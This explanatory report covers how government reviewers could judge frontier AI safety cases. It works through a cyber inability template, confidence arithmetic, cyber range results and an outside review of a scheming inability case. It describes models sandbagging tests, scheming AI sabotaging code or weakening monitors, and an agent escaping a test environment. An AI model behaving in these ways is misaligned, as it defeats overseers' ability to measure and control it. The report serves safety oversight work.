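# Training government reviewers to assess frontier AI safety arguments

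## What a safety argument is and who reviews it

A safety argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence about a system to the conclusion that the system is safe enough to use. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical sites write this reasoning down in a document called a safety case, which a regulator must approve before granting them a licence. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have started to write similar documents, although no national law in Britain or the United States requires them to. Someone in government then needs to tell sound arguments from weak ones, which is a different skill from testing a model.

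Safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with prescriptive rules. Regulators in energy and transport traditionally told companies how to design their products. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave a company little reason to think through how its own plant might fail. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces this history and describes the alternative, in which the developer chooses its own methods and reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer gives them convincing reasons to think otherwise. This freedom is attractive for AI because experts have little confidence about which precautions would reliably keep a frontier model safe. It also makes the reviewer's work harder, because there is no fixed list of requirements to check against.

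### The parts of a safety case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), which explains the institute's interest in safety cases, uses a definition from the UK Ministry of Defence. A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", and it must show in a convincing, understandable and logically sound way that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The application and environment matter because a company that shows its model is safe behind its own chat interface has shown very little about the safety of the same model once anyone can download it.

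To illustrate the parts of a safety argument, suppose a village puts up a temporary footbridge over a stream for a weekend music festival, and the parish council wants to know whether it is safe to use. The builder's case might run as follows.

- Claim: the bridge will carry visitors across the stream all weekend without collapsing.
- Evidence: the builder stood four tonnes of water barrels on the deck for a day, and nothing bent.
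- Argument: stewards will let at most 40 people on at a time, and 40 people at 80 kilograms each weigh 3.2 tonnes. The bridge has already held more than that, so it will hold them.

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. The barrels may have been only half full, which would make the evidence bad. The stewards may go home at midnight while the festival continues, which would make the claim about 40 people false. The most serious doubt concerns the inference. People at a music festival jump, often in time with each other, so a deck that holds four tonnes of still water may not hold three tonnes of dancers. Repeating the barrel test would not reveal this problem.

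Safety engineers have notations for drawing such reasoning as a diagram. One, called claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), breaks a case into the same parts as the list above. In CAE, an "argument" is only the justification that connects one claim to one piece of evidence. Buhl and colleagues follow a different notation, Goal Structuring Notation, in which an argument is the whole hierarchy of smaller claims that together imply the main one. A reviewer has to know which sense a document uses, because an objection to a single link does not necessarily defeat the whole case.

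According to the same paper, a safety case consists of objectives, scope, arguments and evidence. The objectives define what "safe enough" means, and the scope sets the conditions under which the reasoning holds. In Buhl and colleagues' example of an imaginary AI model, the risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more reaches one in ten million per year. The scope covers internet access for anyone with a free account. It also includes a margin for later improvement: a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and additional training with a tenth of the original computing power. Once improvements use up that margin, the case lapses and the developer has to write another.

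The imaginary developer relies on an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a particular harm. The developer consults experts to set red lines, such as a level of hacking skill, and then runs evaluations to show that the model stays below each line. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The obvious questions for reviewers are whether the experts drew a line too high and whether the testers failed to bring out everything the model can do. AISI has published a template for this kind of argument, which it called a proof of concept. AISI thinks a full case would also need evidence about the company, such as whether the relevant staff have the right training.

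Inability arguments are the best understood type, but Buhl and colleagues expected that models would eventually cross the red lines. Developers would then have to argue that safeguards contain the model (control), that the model reliably refrains from harm (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have judged it safe (deference). In 2024 there were no well-established methods for supporting any of these arguments, and the need for them has grown since. Britain's minister for AI told Parliament in September 2026 that the length of hacking and other cyber tasks that frontier models reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well ahead of that trend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The minister also reported that an AI agent had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Reviewers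 who train on inability arguments may not be prepared to assess the other types, which are harder.

AISI gave much the same reason for taking up safety cases. It said in 2024 that models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough. Much stronger models would need other kinds of argument, and nobody could yet write a full safety case for them. AISI therefore proposed to begin with sketches. A sketch is a partial or illustrative safety case that researchers publish to show how an argument might run, with guesses where the evidence does not yet exist. AISI wanted the guesses to be detailed, reasoning that readers can check a detailed sketch for holes more easily than a high-level argument. It also planned to evaluate sketches informally and to have red teams, whose task is to break a method, attack them. This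 was in effect a modest programme of practice review, in which people review a case to learn or to try out a method and no legal decision depends on the result.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) identifies what it calls core issues in how writers on AI alignment understand safety cases and why they want them. It counts the work of Buhl and colleagues, and later work at AISI, as part of that literature. It proposes bringing in established methods from safety assurance, the engineering discipline in which safety cases developed. If the criticism is right, a review team made up only of machine-learning researchers would have the same blind spots as the people whose safety cases it reviews.

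### From the writer to the decision

A safety case is meant to inform a decision, usually a "go/no go" one such as whether to release a model. Buhl and colleagues describe a process with three stages. First, the developer writes the case. Next, an independent party reviews it, which may be an outside auditor, a regulator, or a separate team inside the company. The case then goes to the decision-maker, for example a board of directors, who can act on both the developer's reasoning and the reviewer's opinion of it.

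In practice, a safety case is likely to be sent back for revision. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an article by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues on AISI's website, includes a diagram in which a red team acts as the reviewer. The red team either returns the case to the writer with comments or passes it on to the decision-maker, who can also send it back. Nuclear regulators go further and comment on early drafts while the developer is still designing the plant. Early involvement gives a reviewer more influence and more to learn from, though it presumably makes judging the finished document with fresh eyes harder.

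In the middle stage, Buhl and colleagues would have reviewers check whether the smaller claims together imply the large one, and whether the evidence for each is relevant and strong. Reviewers should also repeat some of the tests themselves and ask whether the assumptions that limit the scope are reasonable. If the developer also chose the objective, reviewers have to judge that choice too, because a flawless argument that a system meets a weak safety standard is worth little. The paper also suggests that a third party could write a "risk case" against the developer's case, so that the regulator reads both. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and accept evidence for what one already believes.

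### Testing, reviewing and deciding

Running an evaluation, reviewing an argument that uses evaluations, and deciding whether to allow a release are separate jobs that are easy to confuse.

A tester takes measurements. At the footbridge, the tester is the person with the barrels. For an AI model, it is a team that gives the model hacking or biology tasks and counts how many it completes. A reviewer asks whether those counts justify the conclusion. This includes checking whether the tasks resemble the harm that people fear, whether a model that fails them would still fail with better tools, and whether the developer has left out another route to the same harm. The decision-maker also has to weigh matters that may appear in neither document, such as the benefits of the release and what the law permits. A chief executive may release a model despite a poor safety case, or hold one back despite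 a good one.

Keeping the jobs separate helps prevent some common mistakes. A government that builds a first-rate testing laboratory still needs reviewers, just as more barrels would not have revealed the problem with the dancers. A critical review is also not a finding that a model is dangerous. If the council rejects the builder's argument, the bridge may still be strong, and the builder may return with a better argument for it.

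One organisation can still do more than one of these jobs. Buhl and colleagues note that a regulator sometimes both reviews the case and makes the decision. Reviewers also need a good working knowledge of testing to tell a careful evaluation from a careless one, but a reviewer with that knowledge can still miss a bad inference.

### The public bodies that might review

Three public bodies are the natural candidates to review safety arguments. One is Britain's AISI, which has over a hundred technical experts. As of December 2026, it has no power to make a developer hand over a model or a safety case, and depends on voluntary cooperation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, criticised this arrangement in a July 2026 report, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

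Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Like AISI, CAISSI works by agreement with companies. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the federal framework for examining new models before release is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

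The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a firmer legal basis because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to manage the risks and report to the office on how they do so.

The British and American bodies are so far known mainly for testing. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations before release and other research. In the September statement to Parliament, Narayan said AISI's purposes were to understand the capabilities and risks of advanced systems, to work with developers to strengthen security and alignment before release, and to ground government policy in independent evidence. Narayan did not list ruling on whether a developer's safety case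 succeeds, although AISI's 2024 plan to examine sketches comes close to that.

### The shortage of reviewers

It is uncertain whether anyone can do this job well at present. Buhl and colleagues write that developers and regulators still have to build the capacity to review safety cases, and they count this among the main obstacles to using safety cases for frontier AI. An ideal review body would have expertise in both frontier models and risk assessment, time to examine each case in depth, access to the model, and the power to demand information. These requirements are hard to meet together inside a company, where the safety team knows the model best but is the least independent, and an ethics board is more independent but has less time and hands-on experience. Regulators have to hire from the same small pool of people as the companies they oversee, and may need to pay more than governments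 usually do.

The paper warns decision-makers against relying heavily on safety cases until reviewers can assess them properly, because in other industries errors and confirmation bias have spoiled safety cases that no capable body examined. It suggests that the problem will probably be worse for frontier AI, since the technology is new and complex and more will depend on the reviewer's subjective judgement. This is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one. Safety cases in general are popular, and practitioners mostly consider them effective, though some critics say they give false assurance. The paper concedes that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work.

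Buhl and colleagues recommend practice as one way to build the missing capacity. Governments could set up provisional review bodies that only advise at first and gain the power to make decisions later. They could also require developers to submit safety cases without giving the regulator any power to penalise them or restrict a release, so that officials gain experience before much depends on their verdicts. But practice improves judgement mainly when people find out whether they were right, and a reviewer who approves a weak argument about a rare catastrophe may go for years without learning of the mistake. A developer that submits its arguments voluntarily can also choose which ones the reviewers see.

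In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and recalled that Britain's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Waiting for a law before training reviewers is therefore risky, because a duty to submit safety cases could start just as badly if it came into force before anyone was able to read them. This section asks what skill reviewing a safety argument requires beyond the skill of testing a model, and how much of it officials can acquire before review becomes compulsory.

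## Judging test results as evidence in a cyber safety case

Hacking is a good subject for a first practice review because a detailed worked argument about it already exists. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at cyberattacks to pose an unacceptable risk, including each step between a test score and that conclusion. This is the inability template that AISI helped to write and called a proof of concept. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes it as the argument that people already make implicitly whenever they cite capability tests to show that a system is safe. The strongest models of 2026 are too capable for this argument to hold, but reviewers should still learn it because arguments that rely on safeguards usually include some claim about what the model cannot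 do.

### From the top claim to the test score

The top claim is that deploying the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Goemans and colleagues did not put a number on "unacceptable", because nobody could then measure a frontier model's risk reliably enough to compare it with one. They assumed somebody else would weigh the benefits and set the limit. A tester can do good work without knowing the limit, but a reviewer has to ask what it is and what kind of release the claim covers.

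Below the top claim, the argument divides into conventional attacks, which resemble past ones, and novel attacks, which do not. Developers can list conventional attacks and test for them, but they can't do this for attacks nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the template therefore relies on the developer's promises to monitor for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case if it finds any, and take the model offline in an emergency. This makes the argument that the model lacks dangerous abilities depend partly on the company's future conduct. The template lists two defeaters here: harm may spread faster than anyone notices it, and developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. Skill at testing models is little help in judging either. A reviewer would want to know who can order a shutdown, whether that person's pay depends on sales, and whether the company has ever rehearsed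 a shutdown.

For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each specifying an attacker, a method and a target. For example, a technical non-expert might use the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The concern is that the AI could raise this person's skills to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. To limit the work, the developer may test only the easiest risk models, reasoning that an AI that fails at these is unlikely to succeed at harder ones. This reasoning is less reliable for AI models than for people, because AI models' abilities are uneven. A model might be very bad at winning an employee's trust over the phone but excellent at finding a flaw in a million lines of code. A reviewer therefore has to ask who ranked the attacks by difficulty and whether anyone checked the ranking against real models. Government reviewers have an advantage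 here because national cybersecurity agencies may know of secret attack methods that the developer has left out.

A developer can't test a model by having it attack a real power grid, so it uses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises meant to predict how the model would perform in a real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden string of text in a target system. One set tests whether the model can find weaknesses, and another tests whether it can exploit them. The weakest step in the argument is probably the inference that a model that fails these challenges would also fail against real infrastructure, and the reviewer has to judge whether that inference holds.

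Setting the pass mark requires knowing how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly, so a reviewer should ask to see the tasks they tried and dropped. Averages can also mislead. If half the tasks involve finding vulnerabilities and half involve exploiting them, a model that solves all the finding tasks and none of the others scores 50%, but it would greatly help a criminal who already knows how to exploit vulnerabilities.

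The developer then chooses how to run the tests. Volunteers can work through the tasks with the AI as a chat assistant, or an AI agent can attempt them, alone or with hints from an evaluator. Volunteers may try less hard than criminals, which would make the AI look less useful than it is. A skilled attacker can also build the model into an agent with tools, and a study of novices using a chat assistant would not detect that danger.

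The lowest step in the argument is a test result, for example that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline. It is accompanied by a claim that the evaluators drew out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation. They do this with better prompts, tools such as a web browser, supporting software and further training on similar tasks. The most demanding standard in Goemans and colleagues' work requires evaluators to continue until more work produces little gain. A reviewer can check this from the records. If the last week of work raised the score from 20% to 30%, the evaluators stopped too early.

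Even thorough evaluators may get less out of a model than a foreign intelligence service that can train it on a private collection of software flaws. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024, but a reviewer cannot assume the same of later ones.

The template also relies on assumptions that certain lists are complete. One is that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only important ways to underestimate a model. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they give no evidence for this. Such assumptions are a good place for a reviewer to start, because running more of the listed tests will never reveal that something is missing from the list.

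### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a model attempts some hacking tasks 50 times and never succeeds. It may still be able to do them. If its true success rate were *p*, the chance of 50 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^50, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. The result therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 5.8% on the success rate, so a rate of 4% is still quite possible. A criminal whose model succeeds 4% of the time has a 98% chance of getting in at least once in 100 independent attempts. To bring the bound down to 1%, the tester would need 299 attempts without a success.

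The bound also applies only to the tasks and level of elicitation tested. Fifty attempts might be ten attempts at each of five tasks, which would reveal little about a sixth. If the evaluators gave the model no tools, the 5.8% limit applies only to the model without tools. The formula produces the same figure regardless of how carefully the test was run.

A reviewer also needs to judge how much a test result should change their confidence, which depends on how a dangerous model would have scored. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 700 are incapable of serious attacks and 300 are capable. A model passes if it stays below the red line. Incapable models pass 95% of the time, while capable ones pass 40% of the time, perhaps because the tasks do not suit them or the evaluators used poor prompts. So 665 incapable models and 120 capable ones pass, and about 85% of those 785 are incapable.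 A pass therefore raises the reviewer's confidence that a model is incapable from 70% to 85%, which is useful but far from proof.

Now suppose that capable models often underperform on purpose, so that 80% of them pass. Then 240 of the 905 models that pass are capable, and the reviewer's confidence rises only to about 73%. The tester's report would be the same in both cases; only the reviewer's assumption about how often capable models hide their ability would differ.

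The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two pass rates. In the first case, an incapable model is about 2.4 times as likely to pass as a capable one, and in the second about 1.2 times. If the ratio were 1, a pass would provide no evidence, however many tasks the test contained. A reviewer can also calculate the pass rate needed for a given level of confidence. For a pass to raise confidence that the model is incapable from 70% to 95%, the test could pass no more than about 12% of capable models. A developer that wants that much confidence should show that its evaluators can detect a capable model, for instance by training one to hide a skill and seeing whether they find it.

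A safety case depends on several claims all being true. If it has five necessary claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9^5, or about 59%. Independence is a risky assumption when the same team wrote all five under the same deadline. Without it, the chance that at least one claim is false could be as high as the sum of the five 10% chances, or 50%, so the chance that all five are true is at least 50%. If the claims are either all true or all false, that chance is 90%. A reviewer who knows only that each claim has a 90% chance of being true can therefore conclude that the chance of all five being true is between 50% and 90%.

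### Assurance 2.0

The safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a method for building and reviewing safety cases that gives such calculations a limited role. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), their manifesto for the method, says that existing safety cases had worked well in traditional industries but were working poorly for autonomous systems built on machine learning. An outside team has since used the method to review a safety case by Google DeepMind.

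The goal is indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. The developer first builds a positive case in which every step is logically valid and the evidence is weighty. Then the developer and outside critics search for defeaters, which are doubts that could undermine the case, and the developer either answers each one or changes the system. Finally, someone lists the remaining minor doubts and decides explicitly whether to accept the risk. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it challenges and every claim that rests on it are unsupported, and any probabilities attached to those claims are meaningless.

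*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), a paper on checking safety cases by computer, defines theories as reusable templates of reasoning that writers fill in for each system. A theory might explain when capture-the-flag scores predict success against real networks. Reviewers could examine the theory once and then check only whether it applies to each new model, which could save a government a great deal of work. However, a mistake in the theory could spread to every safety case that uses it.

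To weigh evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby compare confidence in a claim before and after the evidence arrives. Someone who was 90% sure a model was harmless before a test and 91% sure afterwards has learned little from it, although 91% sounds impressive. One of their measures is the difference between the two probabilities. In the earlier example, this difference is about 15 percentage points if capable models pass 40% of the time, and 3 or 4 points if they pass 80% of the time. Another measure uses the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

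The same approach shows when a second test is worth running. New evidence adds most when it is likely if the claim is true but not already likely given the earlier evidence alone. A second test with the original pass rates, 95% and 40%, and with errors unrelated to those of the first, would raise the reviewer's confidence from 85% to about 93%. Repeating the first test with the same prompts might add nothing, since a model that wrongly passed once would probably pass again.

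### An attempt to calculate confidence

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to part of the cyber template's branch on novel attacks. This part claims that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The paper allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. The total is seven days only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends. Assurance 2.0 requires the writer to state that assumption as a separate claim, which a reviewer can then challenge. The paper also attaches two defeaters to this part of the case: attackers have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks, and executives under pressure might not follow the shutdown plan.

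Barrett and colleagues estimated probabilities by adapting the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of each other's answers and then revise their own. Their 50 experts were all copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist and futurist. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if their estimates were close enough, and those with the steadiest estimates got the most weight. The researchers first tried the panel on 100 questions about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened.

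Barrett and colleagues then had the panel estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth, 19%, was for the possibility that a model schemes to keep further training from bringing out its abilities. The estimates varied little when the procedure was repeated, which Barrett and colleagues considered a strength, but this consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. Fifty copies of one model share its blind spots, and a panel that gives nearly the same answer to seven very different doubts may be unable to tell them apart. Good calibration doesn't show that it can, because a forecaster who predicts the average chance of rain every day is well calibrated but can't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

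Barrett and colleagues combined confidence across the fragment using hypothetical inputs instead of the panel's estimates. They gave its seven components probabilities between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these gives about 17%, and adding up the doubts gives a lower bound of zero. For the fragment alone to reach 95%, each component would need about 99.3%. The paper states that both calculations assume independent claims, but only the multiplication does, since the lower bound holds however the doubts are related.

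With this arithmetic, every extra claim with any doubt attached lowers the total, so a developer who writes out all its assumptions gets a worse figure than one who leaves half of them unstated. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the result upwards for thoroughness, but the size of the adjustment is also a matter of judgement.

The numbers are more useful for deciding what to investigate next. In the hypothetical fragment, refuting the doubt about slow detection raises confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the doubt about executives raises it only to 20%. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a team start with doubts about the logic, since these can invalidate the whole argument, and then address those that might force a redesign. They rank the rest by how likely each is to hold, how much refuting it would add to confidence, and how much work it would take to resolve.

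### Whether the numbers are too subjective

Many safety engineers distrust quantitative methods for assessing confidence in safety cases. Barrett and colleagues cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who found that the inventors of these methods usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them, and that some methods gave implausible results. In another study they cite, researchers interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. A sceptic would say that nobody knows how often a capable model would pass a given test, so the 40% in the earlier example is a guess, and using it in a calculation makes the guess look like a measurement. Goemans and colleagues had a similar worry when they left their risk threshold without a number.

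Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they apply probabilities only to cases whose logic has already passed a check, and that their formulas are deliberately cautious. But they concede much of the objection by saying that the absolute figures for higher-level claims mean little and are useful only for comparisons, such as between two versions of an argument.

A better reply is that reviewers who refuse to write down a number are still guessing. Anyone who accepts a clean test as proof of safety has assumed that capable models hardly ever pass. If one reviewer puts the pass rate for capable models at 40% and another puts it at 80%, they know what they disagree about and can design an experiment to settle it. They do not need to start with the same probability that the model lacks the capability. If capable models pass 40% of the time, a reviewer who started at 50% would end at 70%, and one who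 started at 90% would end at about 96%, but both could report the same likelihood ratio of 2.4. The objection therefore holds for assigning a single probability to a whole safety case, but mostly not for using probabilities to examine one piece of evidence.

Barrett and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers a diagram that shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the degree of scientific agreement alongside the confidence figure. In their example the confidence figure is low, and they think a decision-maker would be right to ask why. A short text should explain the diagram and define terms such as "unacceptable risk", for instance as a stated probability of losing more than a stated sum of money.

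Evaluators would also attach what Bloomfield and Rushby call a sentencing statement, in which they give their verdict on the case and the reasons for it. They must list the doubts they explored and the evidence that would have disproved the claim. Writing the statement would be a good exercise for trainees even if no official read it, because it is hard to say what evidence would disprove an argument one has only skimmed.

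They recommend telling executives that a harm has a 10% chance of happening, rather than a 90% chance of not happening, because people take more risks after hearing the reassuring version. This advice is more doubtful, because a public reviewer who always picks the more alarming wording is also steering the decision. The reviewer could give both versions instead.

### When an inability argument expires

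AISI warned in its account of the template that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. Two years later, two models performed well above the level of the template's apprentice. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports how three OpenAI models performed on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) to date. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research and, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, has no deliberately planted way in.

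The models started on a machine with access to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's computers. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

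A reviewer should examine an alarming result as closely as a reassuring one. The calculation for 50 failures also applies to successes. Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% lower bound of about 78% on the success rate, again only for that network and set-up. With GPT-6 Astra, a reviewer would ask what happened in the runs that did not finish.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the caveats in AISI's technical report. The network had automated protection on its computers but no human or AI defenders responding to the attack. It was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. AISI had to turn off a Windows security feature, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These caveats limit what the result shows about attacks on a well-defended company.

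AISI also tested the models with their safeguards switched off, but the results still count against an inability argument, which has to hold without safeguards. The technical non-expert in the template needs only an apprentice's help to reach the threshold, while these models did original security research and built their own tools. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets but still concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

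OpenAI has also given up the argument. It classes a model as "Critical" if, for example, the model can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating at launch, and AISI said its results supported the rating for both models.

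OpenAI now relies on safeguards. It reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% get through. If every attempt had that chance independently, a persistent attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within eight tries. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts, so a reviewer would next ask how quickly the monitoring would catch someone on the second or third try.

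Developers can still use the inability argument for weaker models, but a reviewer who accepts it must decide how long to accept it for. That should depend on how far the test result is from the red line and how fast models are improving. Suppose the red line is a hacking task that takes a skilled person eight hours, and the model can reliably complete two-hour tasks. The gap is two doublings. At the five-month doubling time that Narayan reported to Parliament, successive models would close it in ten months or less. A model that nobody retrains should improve more slowly, through better prompts, tools and supporting software. Ten months may therefore be cautious for a fixed model, but it is too long for a product that the developer keeps updating.

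AISI's experience is a reason to shorten any such estimate. In April the institute reported that a model had for the first time completed its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. It then spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said after the test that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure had given no warning that later models would succeed every time. Reviewers should prefer tests that measure partial progress, because repeated failures on a pass-or-fail test do not show how close a model is to succeeding.

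An expiry date should only be the latest point at which a safety case lapses. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that safety engineers treat a safety case as a document to maintain from the start of development until the system goes out of use. Goemans and colleagues include a protocol for revising the case when circumstances change, and a reviewer could make it stricter by naming the events that end the approval. These could include further training, a new tool that raises the model's score on the original tests, and a similar model elsewhere crossing the red line. Somebody other than the developer should watch for these events, since a company has little reason to look for evidence that its approval has lapsed.

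An expiry date on a safety argument is much less useful for a model that anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw the copies when the date arrives. The argument would have to hold for as long as people might use the model. A reviewer may therefore have to reject an inability argument for a downloadable model, even if the same argument would have been good enough for six months for a model available only through the company's own interface.

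## An outside team reviews Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

Unlike the cyber template, the inability argument that Google DeepMind published in May 2025 concerns a real model, the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reports on a practice review in which six outsiders tried to find flaws in that argument. They came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, the research group SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. The closest earlier work they knew of was METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the reviewers had more contact with Anthropic.

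### DeepMind's argument

A model schemes if it covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way when used inside the company. They reasoned that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. The first is top human-level stealth, or skill at getting round oversight. The second is basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running.

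Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the same argument to a later model. DeepMind expects a scheming AI system to do harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions, which it reasons would take top human-level stealth. Ordinary oversight, it argues, has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill.

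DeepMind tested for the two abilities with five stealth tasks and eleven situational awareness tasks. In one stealth task, the model works in customer support and can clear tickets faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In one situational awareness task, the job needs a longer answer than a settings file allows the model to write. The model succeeds only if it notices the limit and edits the file.

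The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and the either-or form means DeepMind needs to be right about only one of the two abilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model secretly has enough stealth and a 10% chance that it secretly has enough awareness. If those chances are independent, the chance that it has both is 1%. But a model that deliberately underperforms could spoil both sets of tests at once, and then the chance could be as high as 10%. The CAE guidance that the reviewers followed discourages either-or arguments because confidence often requires both halves. The reviewers advised DeepMind to argue that the model lacks both abilities.

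### From background reading to a list of doubts

Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the review for three months, and the team's total was roughly four person-months. Between them they knew system safety, AI governance, machine learning and evaluations, but some had never worked on a safety case. Phuong clarified the intended top claim before they started, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on what the company had published.

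The team began by studying safety cases, CAE and Assurance 2.0, the method for finding and answering defeaters. A week later each member read DeepMind's paper alone, wrote down any doubts and judged whether the argument was complete. All of them found it incomplete. They read alone so that they wouldn't settle too early on one another's opinions.

The team then checked the scope and could not establish the document's purpose. Members listed 14 possible purposes, from supporting a release decision to heading off regulation. They also found no definition of "severe harm". In a separate paper, DeepMind researchers had described it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers used New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale to define severe harm as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than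 100 people or causes thousands of casualties.

The top claim was also broader than the argument for it. In DeepMind's diagram, the claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text covers only harm through scheming. "Internal deployment" might mean deployment within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

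DeepMind had published no model of the system, so Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues next drew their own, with 11 components that include memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve the AI's work. They say DeepMind's tests cover only one component, the language model at the core, and that the others could supply what it lacks. Stored notes from earlier sessions could tell a model about its surroundings, and software that chains together actions that each look harmless could produce a harmful result. The objection is slightly overstated for later tests, since Google ran Gemini 3 Pro with supporting software for reasoning and planning, but that is still much less than a full deployment.

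The reviewers went on to trace four routes to severe harm:

- A misaligned model weakens monitoring code or safety tests, and a more capable successor takes advantage months later.
- Staff hand over more and more work to AI until nobody understands the systems well enough to intervene.
- A misaligned model attacks directly, building up knowledge and access through its normal tasks.
- An employee makes a mistake, such as running a safety test with a privileged account and an open internet connection.

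The routes that begin with overreliance or an employee's mistake don't require stealth or situational awareness. They are counterexamples to the claim in DeepMind's diagram, but they mostly don't affect the narrower claim about scheming. DeepMind could answer much of this criticism by rewording one sentence.

The reviewers also used the four routes to decide how strict to be. They judged that the possible harm was severe, that many people could be exposed to it, and that staff might be unable to control it. In cars or aircraft, that combination would require the most demanding level of assurance. Much of the rest of their report depends on this judgement. A reviewer who thought DeepMind's staff could easily stop a misbehaving model would have written a milder report.

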